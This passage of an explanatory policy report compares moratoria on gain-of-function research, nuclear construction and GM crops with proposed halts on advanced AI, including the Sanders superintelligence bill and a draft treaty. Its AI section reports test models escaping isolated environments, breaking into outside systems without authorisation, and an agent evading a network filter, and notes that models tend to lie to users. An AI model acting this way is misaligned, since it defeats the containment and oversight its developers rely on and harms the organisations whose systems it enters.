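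Lipsitch has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, and he cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he says agencies could carry out the 2026 policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The text therefore does not make clear what the policy forbids, even to a supporter of strict controls.

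### Relying on scientists to report themselves

Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either restricted category, and an official at the institution must certify the answer. A scientist who gets an unexpectedly dangerous result must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

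This gives scientists more reason to be careful than they had in 2017, when the agency's staff made the decision and there was no penalty for a missed referral. The new review body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say fall outside the rules. But harsh penalties combined with vague definitions could lead scientists to report harmless projects to protect themselves, or to avoid the subject altogether. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

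The new body, officially called the independent third-party review body, is also less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up and can reject its advice. Reason points out that only Congress could create public oversight outside the department that pays for the research. Members of both houses introduced bills for an independent board in March 2025.

### Private money and foreign laboratories

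Neither pause made the research illegal. As with the limits on stem cells, scientists could continue with money from other sources. In October 2022 a team at Boston University drew criticism for a study of a hybrid coronavirus. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to consult the agency. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, but the federal review did not cover it.

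The 2026 policy only partly closes this gap. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must now report their privately funded gain-of-function work every year. The government only encourages institutions that receive none, including many companies, to adopt similar rules. It concedes that stopping the research everywhere in the country would require a new law. GAO has long wanted a single federal body to assess the risks from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work.

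American rules have even less influence abroad. The policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and for work elsewhere by listed foreign institutions. This ends American responsibility for what happens in those laboratories, but it also removes a source of influence, because the government can no longer demand safety records as a condition of funding. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the policy could help bring other countries up to American standards. That would require them to want American grants, and China can easily fund its own research.

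### The case for the research and the case for stopping it

Virologists who defend the research argue that viruses already undergo such changes in nature. H5N1 has spread to American dairy cattle, and between 2024 and December 2025 doctors confirmed 41 human infections linked to dairy herds. The ferret studies of 2012 identified the types of mutation that might let the virus spread between people, so scientists can look for similar changes in samples from cows and farm workers. One report that GAO reviewed found that some of this knowledge cannot be obtained any other way. Segal would rather pay for safer buildings and better training than prohibit work that helps detect and treat disease.

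But the benefits are hard to prove. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One sceptic said that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody can know whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear outside one. GAO has become more cautious too. In 2023 it wrote that this type of research had led to influenza vaccines, but in 2026 it reported no broad agreement that the research had directly produced any.

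People who favour the pauses argue that an accident in most fields harms the people nearby, but a pandemic virus could kill millions who gained nothing from the experiment and had no say in it. They consider even a small chance of escape too high if the benefits are uncertain and other methods can answer many of the same questions. Some virologists agree, including Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and praises the separate review for borderline work.

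The literature that GAO reviewed did not identify any illness or outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts believed beyond a reasonable doubt that the research had caused COVID-19. Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but also found other explanations plausible, including spread from wild animals. If the research did cause the pandemic, the pauses were too weak and too late. If it did not, the lack of a known disaster is reassuring but only weak evidence that the research is safe, because many years without one would also be expected under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates.

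The biosecurity argument is convincing for the few experiments that could produce a virus able to spread worldwide. It justifies outside review of each one, and perhaps refusing to fund some of them. It is a much weaker justification for suspending tuberculosis research for more than a year, because most of the suspended projects probably do not pose a risk of uncontrollable spread.

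## Nuclear power: when licensing slows or stops building

Between 1978 and 2012 the US government did not authorise the construction of any new nuclear power plants, although no federal law forbade it. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, say that its requirements amounted to a ban. Its defenders answer that electricity companies stopped applying because they no longer needed the plants or could not pay for them. Regulation made reactors much more expensive, but companies had almost stopped ordering them before the strictest rules took effect.

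### How a reactor gets its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and let private companies own reactors under licence. It made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for building weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the agency tried to keep people safe without regulating so heavily that it held back the industry. Many people doubted that an agency could police an industry it was supposed to promote. Congress passed a law splitting the commission in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

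The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains the two-step procedure used to license most of today's plants. A company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a safety analysis of the site and proposed design. NRC staff and an independent advisory committee review the application, and a three-member board must hold a public hearing. The company later submits the final design to get an operating licence, and people whose interests are affected can request a second hearing.

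Under this procedure a company could start building before it had finished the design, but it could also spend billions on a plant and then be unable to run it. This happened to the owner of Shoreham, a plant on Long Island that cost about $6 billion. After it was built, the county and the state refused to take part in the emergency planning that the NRC required. The NRC granted a full licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, and it never operated commercially.

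That year the NRC introduced a combined licence covering both construction and operation. The applicant must supply nearly all the design information at the start. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and opponents can get a late hearing only by showing that the plant fails them. A company can also have a site or a standard design approved in advance, and opponents cannot reopen those questions when the company applies for the licence.

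### Orders fell before the accident

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the U.S. Energy Information Administration, counted reactor orders and cancellations through the end of 1982.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

The collapse began before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in March 1979, although people often blame the accident for it. Orders had already dropped from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and more than half of the 100 cancellations in the table came before the accident. Utilities cancelled more reactors after 1982. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) includes those later cancellations and puts the share that came before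 the accident at 40 percent.

The most common reason was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Lower forecasts played a part in about half of the 100 cancellations. Utilities blamed difficulty in raising money for 44, and said it was the only reason for five. They cited changing or uncertain regulation for 37, but never as the only reason. In 18 cases another source of power had become cheaper, and in six a state refused permission. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed slower growth in demand first. The utilities supplied most of these reasons themselves, and it was easier for them to blame regulators or lenders than their own poor forecasts.

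Weak demand cannot fully explain why utilities cancelled so many reactors, because it affected coal plants too. From 1972 to 1982 utilities cancelled almost 110,000 megawatts of nuclear plants, compared with about 23,000 megawatts of fossil-fuel plants. Reactors were more vulnerable to weak demand because they took longer to build, they cost more, and their final cost was uncertain. Regulation made all three problems worse. After Three Mile Island, for example, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months, while owners kept paying interest on plants they could not run.

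In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, concluded that no utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor. One plant in Washington State stood unfinished after its owner had spent $2.1 billion on it.

### How much did regulation add to the cost?

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. These costs exclude interest, as if each plant were built in a single night. They rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inevitably become more expensive.

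Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses their data to argue that the American increase was a policy choice. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke mainly blames the new safety requirements regulators imposed on half-built plants, where workers sometimes had to tear out finished work. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction had already grown from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

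The 2.8 figure probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, costs had already risen by 190 percent among reactors started after 1967 and finished before the accident. Reactors still unfinished in 1979 had mostly started later, when costs were already higher, or were running late for other reasons. Some owners also coped far better than others. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, gives the example of St. Lucie 2 in Florida. Its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive American reactors of the period cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

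In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the causes of rising construction costs directly by following 61 categories of cost for one standard type of plant from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. This figure does not measure the cost of regulation, although Pielke links indirect costs to it. Changing rules certainly required more engineering and paperwork, but a badly organised site also needs more supervision.

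Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Safety staff interrupting work accounted for about 30 percent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017. Design changes, including a much thicker steel shell, accounted for roughly another 30 percent, and most of the rest came from falling productivity. Construction workers told interviewers they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours. A survey at six plants attributed 27 percent of the lost time to waiting for missing materials and tools, a delay that no safety rule required.

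The 30 percent figure counts only direct interference, but safety rules also influenced the design and probably the workers' morale. The figure also covers only the containment building, whose materials and labour made up just 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total cost.

Koomey and colleagues object that overnight costs leave out interest, one of the largest expenses. In a made-up example, a company borrows $5 billion in equal amounts at the start of each year of construction. At 10 percent interest, it owes $6.7 billion after five years. If it spreads the same work over ten years, it owes $8.8 billion, so the delay costs about $2.1 billion. At 3 percent interest, the same delay costs only about $0.4 billion. Regulators who delayed a plant around 1980, when interest rates were very high, therefore added far more to its cost than they would have when rates were lower.

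Experience abroad suggests that licensing by itself does not stop construction. France also required safety approval, but according to Pielke it typically built its standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months, while American reactors eventually took 150 to 200. France had a single national utility that repeated the same design, whereas American utilities bought many designs from competing suppliers. Koomey and colleagues warn that France's official cost figures are incomplete and that South Korea's come from its nuclear utility without an independent audit. The evidence that other countries controlled costs is therefore weaker than the evidence that costs rose in the United States.

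### Vogtle and the licences nobody used

In February 2012 the NRC issued a combined licence for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The review had taken almost four years. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and to finish in 2016 and 2017. They finished in 2023 and 2024, at a cost of about $35 billion.

Most of the delay came after the licence. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that attributes the delay to incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries of prefabricated sections, workers who had never built a reactor, and components that failed tests 40 to 80 percent of the time. The NRC was partly responsible, because a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts had forced the supplier to change the design before construction began. But a quicker licence would not have solved the other problems. The owners of a similar project in South Carolina, which had a licence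 for the same type of reactor, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Other companies obtained licences and never used them. In January 2017 the NRC listed six sites with combined licences, but companies were building at only two. Applicants for six other sites, including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Bellefonte in Alabama, asked to withdraw, according to a later NRC list. Companies started to build only two of the projects approved under the 1989 rules, and Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats an incorrect claim that the NRC approved only two plants under those rules.

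By then cheap natural gas had made reactors even harder to justify. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, judged that high construction costs had made a revival unlikely even before the Fukushima accident in Japan that year. Companies with unused licences were not waiting for the regulator, although critics would be partly right to reply that decades of regulation had raised construction costs and left the country without experienced builders.

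### The regulator's critics and defenders

The critics' best argument is that the NRC has an incentive to be too cautious, because Congress and the public will blame it for a reactor accident but hardly anyone blames it for a plant that a company never built. Utilities that gave up reactors often burned coal instead, and pollution from coal kills people every year even without an accident. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) cites this history as a warning against a single agency for AI and quotes the Trump administration's complaint that the NRC "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks".

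Applicants also pay for their own reviews. In the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke contrasts the tens of millions of dollars in fees for a reactor with the few thousand that a gas developer pays to file. A large utility can afford the reactor fees, but they may discourage a small company with a new design.

Defenders point out that many of the changes regulators required at unfinished plants addressed real hazards. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that disabled much of a reactor's emergency cooling equipment. The NRC would have been negligent if it had applied the resulting fire rules only to future plants. The Energy Information Administration, which had no stake in defending the NRC, found that operating reactors had revealed many unforeseen safety problems, although it thought the regulatory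 process had not been equipped to handle them efficiently.

Nobody knows how many accidents the stricter rules prevented. The industry had reason to want some of these rules, since the accident at Three Mile Island hurt every company that owned a reactor. The critics are most convincing when they object to rules that change during construction. Pielke proposes requiring the NRC to find a substantial hazard before ordering such a change. The fire at Browns Ferry exposed a hazard that would have met that test, but many lesser changes could have waited for the next plant.

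### California's unmet condition

California adopted an open-ended moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1976. Under the law, the state's energy commission cannot approve a site for a new plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. The law exempted plants already under construction. Legislators passed it days before a referendum on a stricter measure, which voters rejected by about two to one.

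Fifty years later, the condition for ending California's moratorium is still unmet. In 1982 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to start taking waste from power plants by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for permanent storage. Nevada fought the plan, the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, and no other site has replaced it. Only the federal government can satisfy the condition, not California or a company that wants to build there.

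Two utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. In April 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it without a dissent. The Court agreed that federal law bars states from regulating radiation safety, but states had always decided how much electricity they needed and which plants were worth the cost, and the 1954 Act had not taken that power away. The justices reasoned that a federal licence permits a company to build a plant but does not require the state to agree that the plant is needed. California argued that without a way to dispose of waste, plants might run out of storage space and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for them. The justices accepted this economic purpose and declined to search for hidden motives.

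The Court upheld the law because of the reason the legislature gave for it. The Court said a state could not impose the same ban out of concern for radiation safety, though two justices would have allowed that too.

Several other states have lifted their restrictions. Wisconsin removed similar conditions on waste disposal in 2016, and Kentucky did so in 2017. Montana repealed its restrictions in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in a law signed in January 2026. None of these states has yet gained a working reactor as a result. Ten years is a short time in this industry, but the lack of results so far suggests that cost was also holding companies back.

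### Faster licensing since 2024

Congress has also tried to speed up federal licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced fees for companies developing advanced reactors and created prizes for the first ones to succeed. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, the NRC had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 2026, to complete them.

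The NRC had completed several major changes by then. In March 2026 it adopted a licensing framework that Congress had requested in 2019. The framework lets companies with unconventional designs show that they meet safety goals without following rules written for water-cooled reactors. In May the NRC introduced general environmental findings. Applicants whose plants stay within set limits can rely on these findings for 100 of the 119 issues considered, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).

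In October the NRC allowed companies to reuse test data from demonstration reactors run by the energy and defence departments in their licence applications. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared this would weaken independent civilian review, especially if some of the data were secret. The NRC replied that it would still evaluate each application itself, and added a clause saying safety standards had not changed (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*).

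A further rule limits contested hearings to 18 months for the most complex cases, 12 for simpler ones and about six for the simplest. Hearings will start soon after a board accepts an objection, instead of waiting for staff to finish their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that the limits apply only to proceedings announced from 3 December, so nobody yet knows whether boards can meet them. The NRC also dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations.

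These changes should make reviews shorter and more predictable, which will save applicants money. They do much less to address the problems that delayed Vogtle after it was licensed. They are also risky because the NRC is losing staff while working to tighter deadlines. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more jobs. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent safety advisory committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). In the first section's decision model, a faster examiner makes licensing cheaper, but that gain can disappear if the examiner also misses more hazards.

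### Europe's halt on modified crops

A licensing system can also stop an activity when officials will not decide, as in the European Union's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, described in the first section. Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one member state, which assessed the risk. If another member state objected, the decision went to a committee of all the governments. If they could not agree, it went to the European Commission.

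The five governments behind the 1999 declaration wanted stricter rules on labelling and on tracing genetically modified ingredients before any new approvals. The Commission could have pushed for decisions on applications, but it often left them waiting. The condition for ending the moratorium was therefore political, and the people who set it had the power to meet it, unlike in California. The Union adopted the new rules by 2003, and in May 2004 the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for sale as food.

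In 2006 the European Union lost a World Trade Organization case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It also ruled against six countries' bans on products the Union had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or question the Union's right to require approval before sale.

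The ruling did little to increase cultivation of the crops in Europe. Approvals for imported food and animal feed resumed, but farmers still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and grown mostly in Spain. In 2015 the Union let member states forbid cultivation without proving a danger to health or the environment, and more than half of them banned it in all or part of their territory.

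## Proposals and attempts to pause advanced AI

In March 2023 more than 1,000 scientists and technology leaders, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No major laboratory agreed. Since then campaigners, researchers and members of Congress have proposed longer, legally binding halts. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, briefly suspended parts of their training after their systems broke into other organisations' computers.

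### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the 2023 letter about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 and use the time to agree on shared safety rules with outside experts. If the laboratories refused, the signatories said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", a line quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

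No government imposed the pause that the March 2023 open letter called for. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month that spring over privacy concerns, but the order did not affect training. In May, Google said it was training a new model, Gemini. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI. That month, seven companies also promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

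Few of the 2023 signatories ran a leading AI laboratory, so most were asking other people to stop, unlike the scientists who called for the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research.

Outsiders also had no way to check who had complied. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-4's successor and would not for some time. This was close to what the letter asked for, but he was describing OpenAI's plans and made no commitment. The models released that July were generally weaker than GPT-4, so they did not show that anyone had trained a system more powerful than GPT-4, which the letter had asked labs not to do.

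In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter statement, which tens of thousands of people signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

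The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the halt, whereas the 2025 statement set two conditions for ending it. Those conditions closely resemble the ones from the 2015 summit on genome editing, and neither the summit nor the statement named anyone to judge whether they had been met. The 2025 statement was also narrower than the letter, because a company could accept it and keep training stronger models as long as it believed that they fell short of superintelligence.

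### What the companies halted themselves

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

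OpenAI responded by suspending some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it stopped this work for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI released its new flagship model, Astra.

A second, broader pause followed in September. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no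 end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes the new safeguards, which include cutting off live internet access during training and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack its own defences.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

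These halts show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice when it has a clear reason. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The companies were also asking whether they could keep a model contained during training, which engineers can answer in weeks, while the signatories of 2023 and 2025 were asking whether anyone should build much stronger models at all.

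In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That month its head, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted. Anthropic's pledge now depends on its lead as well as on the danger of its models, so it is weakest when several companies are close together and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

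When Sanders announced his bill in September, his office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their statements about pausing. That was too harsh, since OpenAI had just paused for two weeks. But his office was right that nothing obliged any company to pause again.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill combines a moratorium, a licensing regime and a permanent ban.

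| Part | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Training or changing advanced AI systems, and deploying unreleased ones | A new department is fully staffed and has made safety rules |
| Licence | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | No end; the department decides who may proceed |
| Ban | Superintelligence, and systems with certain warning signs | Only if Congress changes the law |

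The moratorium would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model), and companies could not release any they had been holding back. They could keep selling models already on the market.

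The freeze on modifications might prevent a company from retraining a model already on sale to remove a dangerous flaw it had discovered. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the department would not yet be operating when the freeze began.

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Ending it would not require a finding that advanced AI was safe. This condition is easier to check than those in the 2025 statement, and officials could meet it without a scientific breakthrough.

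But the length of the pause would depend on appointments and hiring. "Fully staffed" is a demanding standard for any agency, and Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI. A president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, or the Senate could refuse to confirm its leaders, and either would prolong the halt. American IVF research went without federal funding for more than a decade because a board that had to review it did not exist. This bill could hold up the private AI industry in a similar way, though supporters of a long halt might welcome that.

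After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

The ban's sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the legislation and introducing it. Their first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The later version, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

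The change matters because OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that roughly equals people at most mental work. Under the first definition, a court might have found that the ban already applied to a product on sale. The second definition makes that less likely, but people could still dispute whether the ban applies, because there is no agreed test for when a system surpasses people in "most" domains.

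The bill also forbids systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions. This part of the ban could apply much more broadly than its title suggests. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt themselves, report that current models already tend to lie to their users. If any such lie counted as a precursor, the bill would ban most of the chatbots that Casar says it would leave alone.

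Self-modification is also hard to define. Lorica asks whether a company would break a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better successors with little human help) by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or by letting an agent run experiments and choose the best result. Programmers do such things every day. He thinks it would be more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

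Under the proposed penalties, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Such severe penalties would make vague definitions matter more, because cautious companies would avoid some lawful work if they could not tell exactly what was prohibited.

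Some AI workers support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Others who worry about superintelligence have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy but would not delay the pause until other countries joined.

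### After the November elections

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. House leaders sent it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both versions lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

They will then have many more allies. Just after the elections, Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate races and 25 House races undecided. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers in the House, wants her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

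Even if Democrats won every undecided race, they would still have only 56 senators and 277 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. President Trump opposes strict limits on AI, and his executive order on the subject rules out compulsory licences for new models. The bill therefore needs many Republican votes or a different president, and it is far from certain that all Democrats would support it. Lorica expects such proposals to have difficulty becoming law but thinks some may become loyalty tests in the 2028 Democratic presidential primary.

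A British bill is less likely to pass. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Even a popular one can fail for lack of debating time, as Enoch Powell's did in 1985.

### Halts on building data centres

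Some places have halted construction of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, mostly over concerns about land, water and electricity. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year halt in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells. Councils impose these halts under their ordinary planning powers, and developers can usually build elsewhere.

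Data centres are unpopular enough for such halts to spread. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of Americans said they would oppose a new one in their community, and 71 percent preferred stricter limits on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The two figures measure different things, since someone may object to a data centre's noise and its effect on electricity bills but have no opinion about superintelligence.

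In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to turn this opposition into national policy. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill's findings, as summarised in *Section by Section* (2026), begin with warnings from Musk and Amodei about catastrophe and lost jobs.

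The exit condition gives the AI industry a reason to want a safety law, since it could not expand without one. But the bill is a poor way to stop dangerous training, because companies could keep training new models in their existing data centres. It might also prevent a hospital or a bank from building a data centre for ordinary computing. The bill would slow the growth of computing power over several years, whereas the superintelligence bill would stop particular training runs on the day it became law.

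Both bills also share a limit, which is that they apply only in the United States.

### A draft agreement for an international halt

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft of a treaty to prevent superintelligence, which the Californian organisation has long argued would probably kill everyone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years if only China joined. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every other state.

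The halt would work in five steps.

1. **Limit training.** The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones would stay free.
2. **Find the chips.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory.
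3. **Gather them in registered sites.** Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. **Inspect how people use them.** Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and were not training forbidden ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the work.
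5. **Restrict research.** The treaty would forbid research that made general AI more capable or made the rules harder to enforce. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

The coalition would block exports of chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

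The treaty would be much stricter than the American bill.

| Operations used in training | Draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Outside the pause |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Outside the pause |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Outside the pause |
| Above 10²⁵ | Forbidden | Paused, then allowed with a charter |

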